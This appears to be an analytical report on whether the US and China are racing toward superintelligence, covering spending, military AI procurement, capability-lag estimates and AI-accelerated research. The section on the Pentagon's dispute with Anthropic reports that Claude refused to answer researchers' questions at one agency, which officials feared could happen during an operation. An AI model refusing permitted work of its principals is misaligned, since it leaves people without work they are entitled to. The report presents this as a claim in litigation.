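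China's AI Plus initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan of March 2026 does, but it commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so this commitment may be weaker than it seems in English. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

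Published plans are limited evidence because governments can hide their intentions. Chips would be harder to hide, since a state project to build AGI would have to bring together a large part of the country's compute. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to do this.

Chinese companies are harder to classify. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the heads of Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has a roadmap that extends to superintelligence. But Chinese researchers disagree about what AGI would be. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Chinese developers who promise to pursue AGI may therefore mean that they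 will build robots.

The claim about different goals has a weakness, because the US government no longer has one clear goal either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. By that definition the United States also wants adoption, which is one of the races Chan says China is running. The two governments may now have more in common than Kahl and Chan suggest, though they share the aim of gaining market share rather than building superintelligence.

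### What the two countries spend

American and Chinese companies invest on very different scales. When Chan testified in April, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. After their first-quarter results, the total was about $725 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Fortune, 2026).

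| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned company investment | About $725 billion in 2026 (four companies) | More than $53 billion over three years (Alibaba) | Tom's Hardware; Chan |
| Share of the world's AI compute | About 70% | About 10% | *The Myth of the AI Race* |
| Money behind one developer | $13 billion in OpenAI from Microsoft alone | About $2 billion in Zhipu AI from all investors | Transformer |

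The four American companies average about $181 billion each for a single year, roughly ten times Alibaba's $18 billion. The comparison is rough because not all of the American money goes to frontier models, and the Chinese figure leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei. The Chinese state has also set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, but it covers robotics and other industries as well.

A gap this large could mean that China is not trying to reach AGI first, or that it is trying but cannot get the chips or the money. Chan accepts that China's approach is partly a matter of necessity, because American export controls and scarcer capital keep Chinese companies from matching American compute.

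Beijing's choices are better evidence of its priorities than the constraints it faces. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, and Kahl worried that the sales would help Chinese companies gain ground. But Brookings reports that Beijing then limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. Those limits partly explain the small orders that Bessent described, which strengthens the evidence that Beijing puts independence ahead of speed.

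### No finishing line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI has no end point like the Moon landing. Their main reason is that knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built the model, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later.

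Anthropic says three Chinese companies trained on its models' answers, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up may also speed up its pursuers. They admit exceptions in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips, where Western leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and skills that nobody can download. An American lead in chips could therefore outlast a lead in models.

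Influence has no obvious end point either. Users can switch to another model when it is cheaper or faster, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on a social network, where each new user makes the product more useful to the others. There is also no agreed way to measure who is ahead. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, lists deployed military systems, research spending, manufacturing and business adoption as possible measures, and warns that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

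In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that superintelligence would give America a lasting monopoly, because Chinese laboratories would follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Roggeveen answers that "race" could still fit, but only if AI were a weapon greater than nuclear weapons and the two countries were in a struggle for survival like the Second World War. It mattered enormously who had the bomb first in 1945, but it's less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

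These arguments are good grounds for no longer comparing AI to the Moon landing, but weaker grounds for denying an arms race, which doesn't need a finish line. For superintelligence, the claim that there is no single race holds only if no lead could become decisive, and critics have to show this from how the technology works. Arbel and Tokson try to do so by arguing that self-improving AI would run into shortages of hardware and electricity, but they concede that its strategic advantages could be enormous.

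### Who told the story

Transformer traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when Beijing published its AI plan. That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

Other companies have used the argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the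 2025 action plan mention China more than 30 times, and cite the rivalry to support measures including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that the state should give up rules that might slow its own developers, because outrunning the rival matters most.

Companies that sell to the armed forces used the story of a race to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. This could at most have been true of government spending, because American companies far outspend Chinese ones.

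Companies have gained from the story of a race, but they may still be right about it. They also disagree about what policies it supports. Anthropic cites the danger from China to argue for tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The story therefore gives a government little guidance on which policy to choose.

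Some of the people who acted on the idea of a race had no commercial interest in it. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation they had with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Several of those officials had been influenced by researchers who feared catastrophe from AI, and the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded two of the institutes involved, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The publication Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. Funding for the debate therefore does not divide neatly between firms that promote the idea of a race and independent critics who reject it.

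In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the dangers of talking about an AI race separately from the dangers of running one. By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh had concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He co-authored the research behind Transformer's history, so his conclusion and that history should not count as independent findings.

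According to a similar passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race to AGI is real but mostly between American companies. This fits the spending figures well. The suggestion that race talk is almost wholly Western is less well supported, because *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that the race argument is also used against regulation in China.

### Looking for a reaction

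In the strict sense of the term, an arms race is a contest in which each side increases its effort mainly because the other does. An increase that follows a rival's move is some evidence of this, and internal records showing that the rival was the reason are better evidence. The best evidence would be one side cutting back after the other did, since domestic ambitions could not easily explain that.

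Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who studied the build-up to both world wars, separated reaction from other motives with a pair of equations. A much simplified version for AI is:

American effort = a + k × Chinese effort

Chinese effort = b + m × American effort

Here a and b are what each country would do anyway, for profit, growth or prestige, and k and m measure how strongly each responds to the other. If k and m are close to zero, the two countries are building independently and there is no arms race, however much they build.

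Kahl puts American companies' share of compute at 70 per cent and Chinese companies' at 10 per cent, so this test sets different thresholds for the two countries. Reaction explains more than half of the American share only if k exceeds 3.5, meaning that each unit of Chinese compute prompts more than three and a half American units. It explains more than half of the Chinese share if m exceeds about 0.07. Nobody has measured k or m, and compute is an imperfect measure of effort. Still, it is hard to believe that what China actually builds accounts for most of the American build-up, though American fears of what China might build could account for more of it.

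The companies' behaviour also suggests that there is no single race. CEPA attributes their investment to profit, and the four big American spenders are competing with one another. Competition from China may change what they work on. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how the Chinese company had done it, but this does not show that Meta spent more.

The American government has reacted more clearly. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, citing concern about China's plans and progress, recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These sums are still small for an arms race. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was "nowhere near large enough" to be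 called one. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he estimated that AI made up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget and described an "adoption competition" instead.

The strongest example of one country reacting to the other is China's drive to make its own chips. That drive began long before the AI boom. China's two largest chipmakers were founded in the 1990s and 2000, and a national plan followed in 2014. But Chan says two rounds of American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first Trump administration cut the telecoms company Huawei off from its Taiwanese chipmaker and blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Biden administration then restricted AI chips and more chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of it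 in 2025.

China was responding here to being cut off from chips, not directly to the size of America's AI programme. A country that loses its grain imports will plant more wheat, but it isn't racing other countries to grow the most. However, chips also have military uses, and the United States imposed the export controls partly for its own security. China's response therefore fits the pattern of a security dilemma, even if the two sides are not yet matching each other's weapons.

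China's reaction to the export controls did not reverse when the United States eased them. After Washington allowed the H200 sales, Beijing limited imports, and its next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. Perhaps China's programme is now far enough along that American policy matters less. Or perhaps Beijing will not rely again on a supplier that has cut it off once. The second explanation seems more likely, given how long Chinese leaders have worried about dependence, so lifting export controls may not undo their effects.

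There is much less sign that countries are reacting to each other over superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think a race to AGI has started, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear race. It also takes the loosening of American chip controls as a sign that Washington does not consistently act as if it were racing. On the other side, China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines*.

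### Fear without a shared goal

Those who call it a race can reply that rivals do not need the same goal. A government that wants AI only for better factories still has to worry if a rival is building something that might disable its missiles. Chan, who denies that Beijing is racing to AGI, also says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He compares the present to the years before the Cuban missile crisis and argues for arms control rather than faster American development.

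Even if a race is real, it may be a mistake for both sides, as the game-theory models suggested. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that the rivals would then have no excuse for giving up on coordination.

The rivalry may also be a real contest for influence rather than weapons. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks neither country is likely to gain a lasting lead large enough to dominate the other. But Chinese rules require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and he expects cheap Chinese models to spread those values abroad. On his account, America can lose important influence even if nobody builds superintelligence, and building a more capable model would not necessarily win it back.

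One worrying argument is that a false story of an AI race can come true once governments act on it. Arbel and Tokson argue that when officials treat AI as a race, each side sees the other's new investments as hostile and responds with its own. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays in which diplomats, scholars and philanthropists question the idea of a contest between two powers. According to the summary of the essays in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the story's power depends less on its accuracy than on its ability to become self-fulfilling.

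The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the belief that the first country to reach AGI would win took hold in Washington. Transformer reports that this belief was part of the reason for the chip controls. The controls sped up a Chinese chip effort that Chan now calls "Manhattan Project-like". One official described Altman's 2017 claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project as a sales pitch, but by 2026 China did have something like one for chips, partly because of American policy.

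Talk of a race may also affect Chinese politics. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening words about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes a plausible way for the idea of a race to spread, by weakening the people in each country who argue against it.

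So far, China does not appear to have joined a race to superintelligence. Sixteen months after an American commission called for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI, China's five-year plan still mentioned only exploring paths towards it. That wording is not conclusive, because a plan drafted over several years may not reflect what Chinese officials now believe. A decision to gather China's scarce chips into one national project would be much stronger evidence that Beijing believed in the race.

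## What armed forces are building

China's five-year plan is vague about AGI, but armed forces have to be more specific when they buy equipment. Most of what they are buying would make sense even if nobody ever built superintelligence. The public record is more detailed for the United States, which publishes far more about its forces than China or Russia does.

### The Air Force's plan to 2047

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) appeared fifteen months after Sharkey warned of a robot arms race and offers a baseline for judging later developments. Gilmore, in *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, reports that General William Fraser, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, presented the plan as a template for the service in 2047.

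Many of the unmanned aircraft of 2009 did little more than carry cameras. The Air Force had bought 442 Wasps and 108 Ravens, hand-launched aircraft with a range of three to ten miles. It aimed to have 185 Predators and 319 Reapers, larger armed aircraft that crews could fly by satellite link from distant bases. An operator could control only one aircraft at a time. The planned force would need nearly 15,000 people, including about 1,650 pilots, 5,500 maintenance staff, and 5,300 people to process and analyse sensor data.

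The planners wanted to reduce this labour in stages. First, one pilot would direct up to four aircraft on routine stretches of a flight. "Loyal wingmen" would then accompany crewed aircraft, and later one pilot would command a whole swarm. The planners expected aircraft to engage targets automatically between 2025 and 2047. Humans would move from being "in the loop", where a weapon needs their approval to act, to being "on the loop", where it acts unless they intervene. All this depended on political and military leaders settling the legal and ethical questions, which the planners urged them to do soon, before the technology developed without their guidance.

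The Air Force replaced the plan with its *RPA Vector* (2014) in February 2014 and retired the Predator in 2018, about two years later than planned. The first prototypes in its current loyal-wingman programme did not fly until 2025. In April 2026 Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, was still calling teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft "the future of combat", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The planners were therefore roughly right about the direction, and they did not overpromise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* noted at the time that they did not forecast the end of crewed flight.

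The planners gave few reasons that involved rivals. Predator patrols had grown by more than 520 per cent since the start of the war on terror, and the Secretary of Defense had told the services to buy as many unmanned aircraft as they could because commanders wanted live video. The planners did write that faster automated decisions were critical to countering adversaries' drones, but put the details in a classified annex on threats. The public text fits Singer's picture of a build-up driven by the wars of the time, and any evidence of a reaction to China or Russia would be in the annex.

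### The American strategy and budget of 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a department release, Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" force built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader. The department's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* describes projects that include drone swarms, software agents for managing battles, faster use of intelligence in weapons, and GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to generative models.

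In the strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told every service, combatant command and defence agency to name at least three further projects within 30 days. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for programme managers, also lists a requirement for "30-day AI Model Parity", which means that military users must have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

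Most of the money is going to drones. In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). About $54 billion of that was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that had received $225.9 million the year before. That is about 240 times as much, but some of the increase is bookkeeping. An official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so the totals don't show how much of the money is new.

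The $54 billion is also only a request, and DefenseScoop reports that $350 billion of the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion total depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass budget measures without opposition votes. Most of the cost of a drone programme is for things other than AI, such as airframes, motors, warheads and spare parts. Even so, $54 billion is about 3.6 per cent of the total, and Hegseth has announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Scharre's 2021 judgement that military spending on AI was nowhere near an arms race was reasonable at the time, but it now needs to be checked again, at least for drones.

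A large budget does not guarantee working weapons. DAWG took over from Replicator, a programme begun under Biden to acquire thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that Replicator struggled to meet its targets for getting drones into service, and that press reports in September 2025 revealed repeated test failures. The Air Force's 2009 plan assumed that industry would deliver the technology in time. Congress might want to examine that assumption before it multiplies the budget.

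### China and Russia, mostly as others describe them

Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI becomes part of weapons, targeting, command and logistics. Much of the recent detail in English comes from American sources, especially the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*. The commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, so it is not a neutral source.

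*الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, published by the Syrian state news agency SANA, summarises the commission's findings on military AI. During 2026 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) practised joint operations by crewed and uncrewed systems, and used AI in exercises to recognise targets, divide them among weapons and advise commanders. China exhibited a drone swarm system called Atlas, robot submarines, and Jiutian, a large aircraft that can release small drones and coordinate them. Exercises and exhibitions show what a country is trying out or wants others to see, but they are weak evidence that the systems would work against an enemy that was jamming their signals.

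Procurement records are better evidence, because a buyer has to specify what it wants and set aside money for it. The commission cites an April study of Chinese military purchasing documents by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that the PLA was actively seeking Nvidia's advanced chips. The documents do not show whether the chips arrived. The PLA probably doubts that Chinese chips are good enough, since it sought American ones despite the export controls.

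The commission also reports that Chinese researchers describe a shortage of varied real-world data for training unmanned systems to recognise objects. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Data from Russian drones in Ukraine may help reduce the shortage.

Pentagon officials, another interested party, called the PLA's recent growth "historic" in their latest annual report on it, according to Noury (2025) in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) cites a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. Both claims concern the large-scale building of ships, missiles and aircraft rather than AI. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, cites the commission's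 report as saying that purges have not stopped the PLA's progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027.

Russia has less advanced AI but much more recent experience of war. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its own targets and contained a small Nvidia computer. Ukraine has a strong motive to emphasise Western parts in Russian weapons, but it also has the wreckage as evidence. According to Gertz, the commission estimates that China supplies 90 per cent of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology. If that is right, Russia is more a customer that tests imported equipment in combat than an independent competitor in AI.

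### Which systems have to do with superintelligence

Sorting the systems by what they do shows how few of them need a frontier model.

| Function | Examples | AI required | Bearing on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Atlas, V2U, American swarms | Small models on board | Very little |
| Targeting and intelligence | Target recognition, analysis of drone video | Mostly specialised models | Little |
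| Command support | Battle-management agents, PLA decision aids | Increasingly, frontier models | Indirect, through demand |
| Cyber operations | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Frontier models help a great deal | Substantial, through shared skills |
| Research and development | Weapons design, new AI methods | Depends on the project | Direct if AI designs better AI |

A drone has to recognise a tank within a fraction of a second, on a battery, possibly with no radio link. A small model trained for that one task suits it better than a huge general model in a distant data centre. Progress in such weapons could change a war over Taiwan, and yet bring superintelligence no closer. (A superintelligence that already existed might find a large robot army useful, which is a different concern.)

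Targeting systems can have terrible effects even with quite modest AI. Israeli journalists reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, with little human checking. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and did not pick targets. On either account, Lavender sorted records about people statistically, which states could do long before chatbots existed. The harm depends on how good the records are and how carefully officers check the results.

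Armed forces use frontier models for command support because a staff officer's work is largely reading, summarising and planning. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Anthropic's Claude models in American defence and security agencies. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 four American developers signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

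Those contracts add up to at most $800 million, about 0.1 per cent of what the four biggest American spenders planned to invest in 2026. On this evidence, the Pentagon is a small customer of an industry driven by civilian demand, and cutting military purchases would barely slow frontier AI. Civilian investment also adds to military power without the armed forces ordering it, so a Chinese planner cannot judge the threat from the Pentagon's budget alone.

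Cyber operations are the known military use of AI most closely connected to superintelligence. A model that can find a flaw in a large program and write code to exploit it has many of the skills it would need to improve AI software. The American government already treats some commercial models as strategic goods. According to Harris and Cho, the Department of Commerce put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 and lifted the controls 18 days later.

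Military research could contribute directly to superintelligence only if it aimed to build AI that improves AI. No publicly described project has that aim. Hegseth's strategy includes adding computing power and recruiting technical talent, which would help such a project but also many ordinary ones. The PLA's search for Nvidia chips is just as ambiguous unless the quantity is known, because a few hundred would be enough for many recognition systems but not for a frontier model.

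### Who decides what a commercial model may do

Armed forces that rely on civilian models also depend on the companies that make them. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company objected to two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

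On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the department exclude a company's products and bar contractors from using them in defence work. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court.

Anthropic won in California in August, when a judge called one designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case requires a hostile motive, and neither court found that Anthropic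 had one. The majority in Washington held that the second law requires only a reasonable fear that the product might fail. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required malice.

The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in service.

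Anthropic and the Pentagon were both arguing about reliability, but Anthropic feared that a weapon run by Claude would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that Claude would not follow instructions. A commander has good reason to worry about both, and removing a supplier's restrictions addresses only the Pentagon's concern. Better testing might help with Anthropic's, but a court order would not make the model more accurate.

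The dispute was still open in late November. Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that companies would stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

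Meanwhile, the Pentagon had agreed by 1 May to use models from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. A company that refuses to allow a particular use of AI can therefore delay it, but can hardly prevent it while competitors are willing to sell. Air Force planners hoped in 2009 that political leaders would settle the ethics of autonomous weapons before the technology arrived, but seventeen years later one of the most visible American disputes over the limits on such weapons is about a supplier's terms of use.

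### Replicator and the Chinese swarms

Both countries' armed forces are building large numbers of cheap drones, so these drones are the best available case for testing whether the two forces are reacting to each other.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | Replicator, then DAWG | Atlas, Jiutian |
| First public sign | August 2023 | November 2024 (Jiutian) |
| Money | About $54 billion requested for 2027, for all unmanned efforts | No published programme budgets |
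| Stated reason | China's larger numbers; later, the spread of drone warfare | A general move to "intelligentized" warfare |

Replicator counts as a move in an arms race in the ordinary sense, with AI as one of the means. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it in August 2023 as an answer to China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. She was responding to the size of China's conventional forces rather than to Chinese AI.

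Officials gave more mixed reasons in 2026. Hurst justified the new budget by citing how drones are changing the battlefield, a lesson drawn largely from Ukraine. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the January strategy as calling the transformation "a race" that is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector, though Hegseth also wants to extend a lead over adversaries.

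There is too little evidence to show that China is reacting to Replicator. Jiutian appeared in public 15 months after Hicks's speech, but an aircraft of that size takes years to design, so its makers had probably begun before she spoke. China may also be learning from Ukraine, as the commission's remarks about Russian drone data suggest. If both countries are buying drones mainly because of what they have seen there, they are not reacting to each other. I still think the American buildup is partly a reaction to China.

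### What secrecy hides

Public knowledge of the American side also has gaps. Hegseth's strategy calls for speeding up the projects in its classified annexes too, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerns AI that improves AI. The public knows about Claude's refusals mainly because Anthropic went to court. Claude's role in combat is even less clear. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article relying on Al Jazeera, says that American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. It does not specify the use, which could range from summarising documents beforehand to helping direct the raid.

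Less is known about China. Open tenders leave out the most sensitive purchases, and foreign observers see the PLA mainly from outside. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on accounts of encounters with Chinese forces from military operators and officials in the United States, India, Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere, most of whom did not want to be named. People with this kind of contact can describe how Chinese pilots fly but not what software their commanders use.

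Even on a battlefield, it is hard to tell whether a weapon operated autonomously. A drone may leave the same wreckage whether its software or its operator selected the target, and the difference may be a setting that someone changed an hour before launch. Outsiders therefore usually cannot verify a government's claim that a human approves every attack.

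## Whether a lead could become decisive

People who want to win the race, and many who want to stop it, think superintelligence might let one great power overpower another, though the drones and decision aids that armed forces are buying would not. For a lead in AI to become decisive, the leader must be well ahead, and AI must make its research much faster. Rivals must also fail to steal or copy the results, and the leader must turn its research into weapons that can defeat nuclear forces before the others catch up. Evidence about the size of the lead is far better than evidence about the other three conditions.

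### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers usually express the lead in months. They take a Chinese model's test results and work out when an American model first did equally well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

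The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so estimates of how far they trail closed models are also a rough guide to China's position. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 they were four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Because the frontier moves in jumps, the lag in months need not match the time OpenAI took to gain those points, but the difference shows that the four-month estimate is rough.

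By DeepSeek's own figures, the Chinese company's V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model in April and found a larger gap, rating it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On abstract puzzles that developers could not see in advance, the scores were 46 and 79 per cent, and on a private programming test they were 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, which may make the models look worse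 than they are. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants the United States to be ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores as a check.

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7 per cent. A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test was. CAISI accounts for difficulty by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds are about 13 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance at a hard task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. But if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves an easy task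 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can be at most three percentage points ahead.

The lead in hacking matters especially because it has direct military uses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matches American models four months older on short tasks, and one nearly seven months older in simulated attacks on whole networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned against assuming that open-weight developers would also match the unusually large jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so their results do not prove that the gap has widened, but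 there is no sign that it is about to close.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |

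These figures mostly compare models that developers have released. A company could be further ahead with an unreleased model, and that lead would matter more at the start of an intelligence explosion.

The American lead in compute is proportionally much larger. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Kahl's more recent figures put the ratio at seven to one.

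### How much AI speeds up research

Epoch AI finds that frontier models have improved at a steady rate, about 14 index points a year, since OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, so progress sped up once, with the new kind of model. If AI were already making AI research much faster, and by more every month, progress should have kept accelerating. But each new point may be harder to gain than the last, in which case AI could be speeding up research somewhat even though progress looks steady.

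Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. The company has commercial reasons to make its models sound impressive, so this result is more believable than a report of a doubling would have been.

A small speed-up today does not rule out a very large one later. If AI did a share f of all research work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would run 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work would double the pace, automating 90 per cent would multiply it by 10, and automating 99 per cent would multiply it by 100. Most of the gain would come when AI took over the last tasks limiting the pace, which are likely to include slow experiments.

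### Putting the measured lead into the illustration

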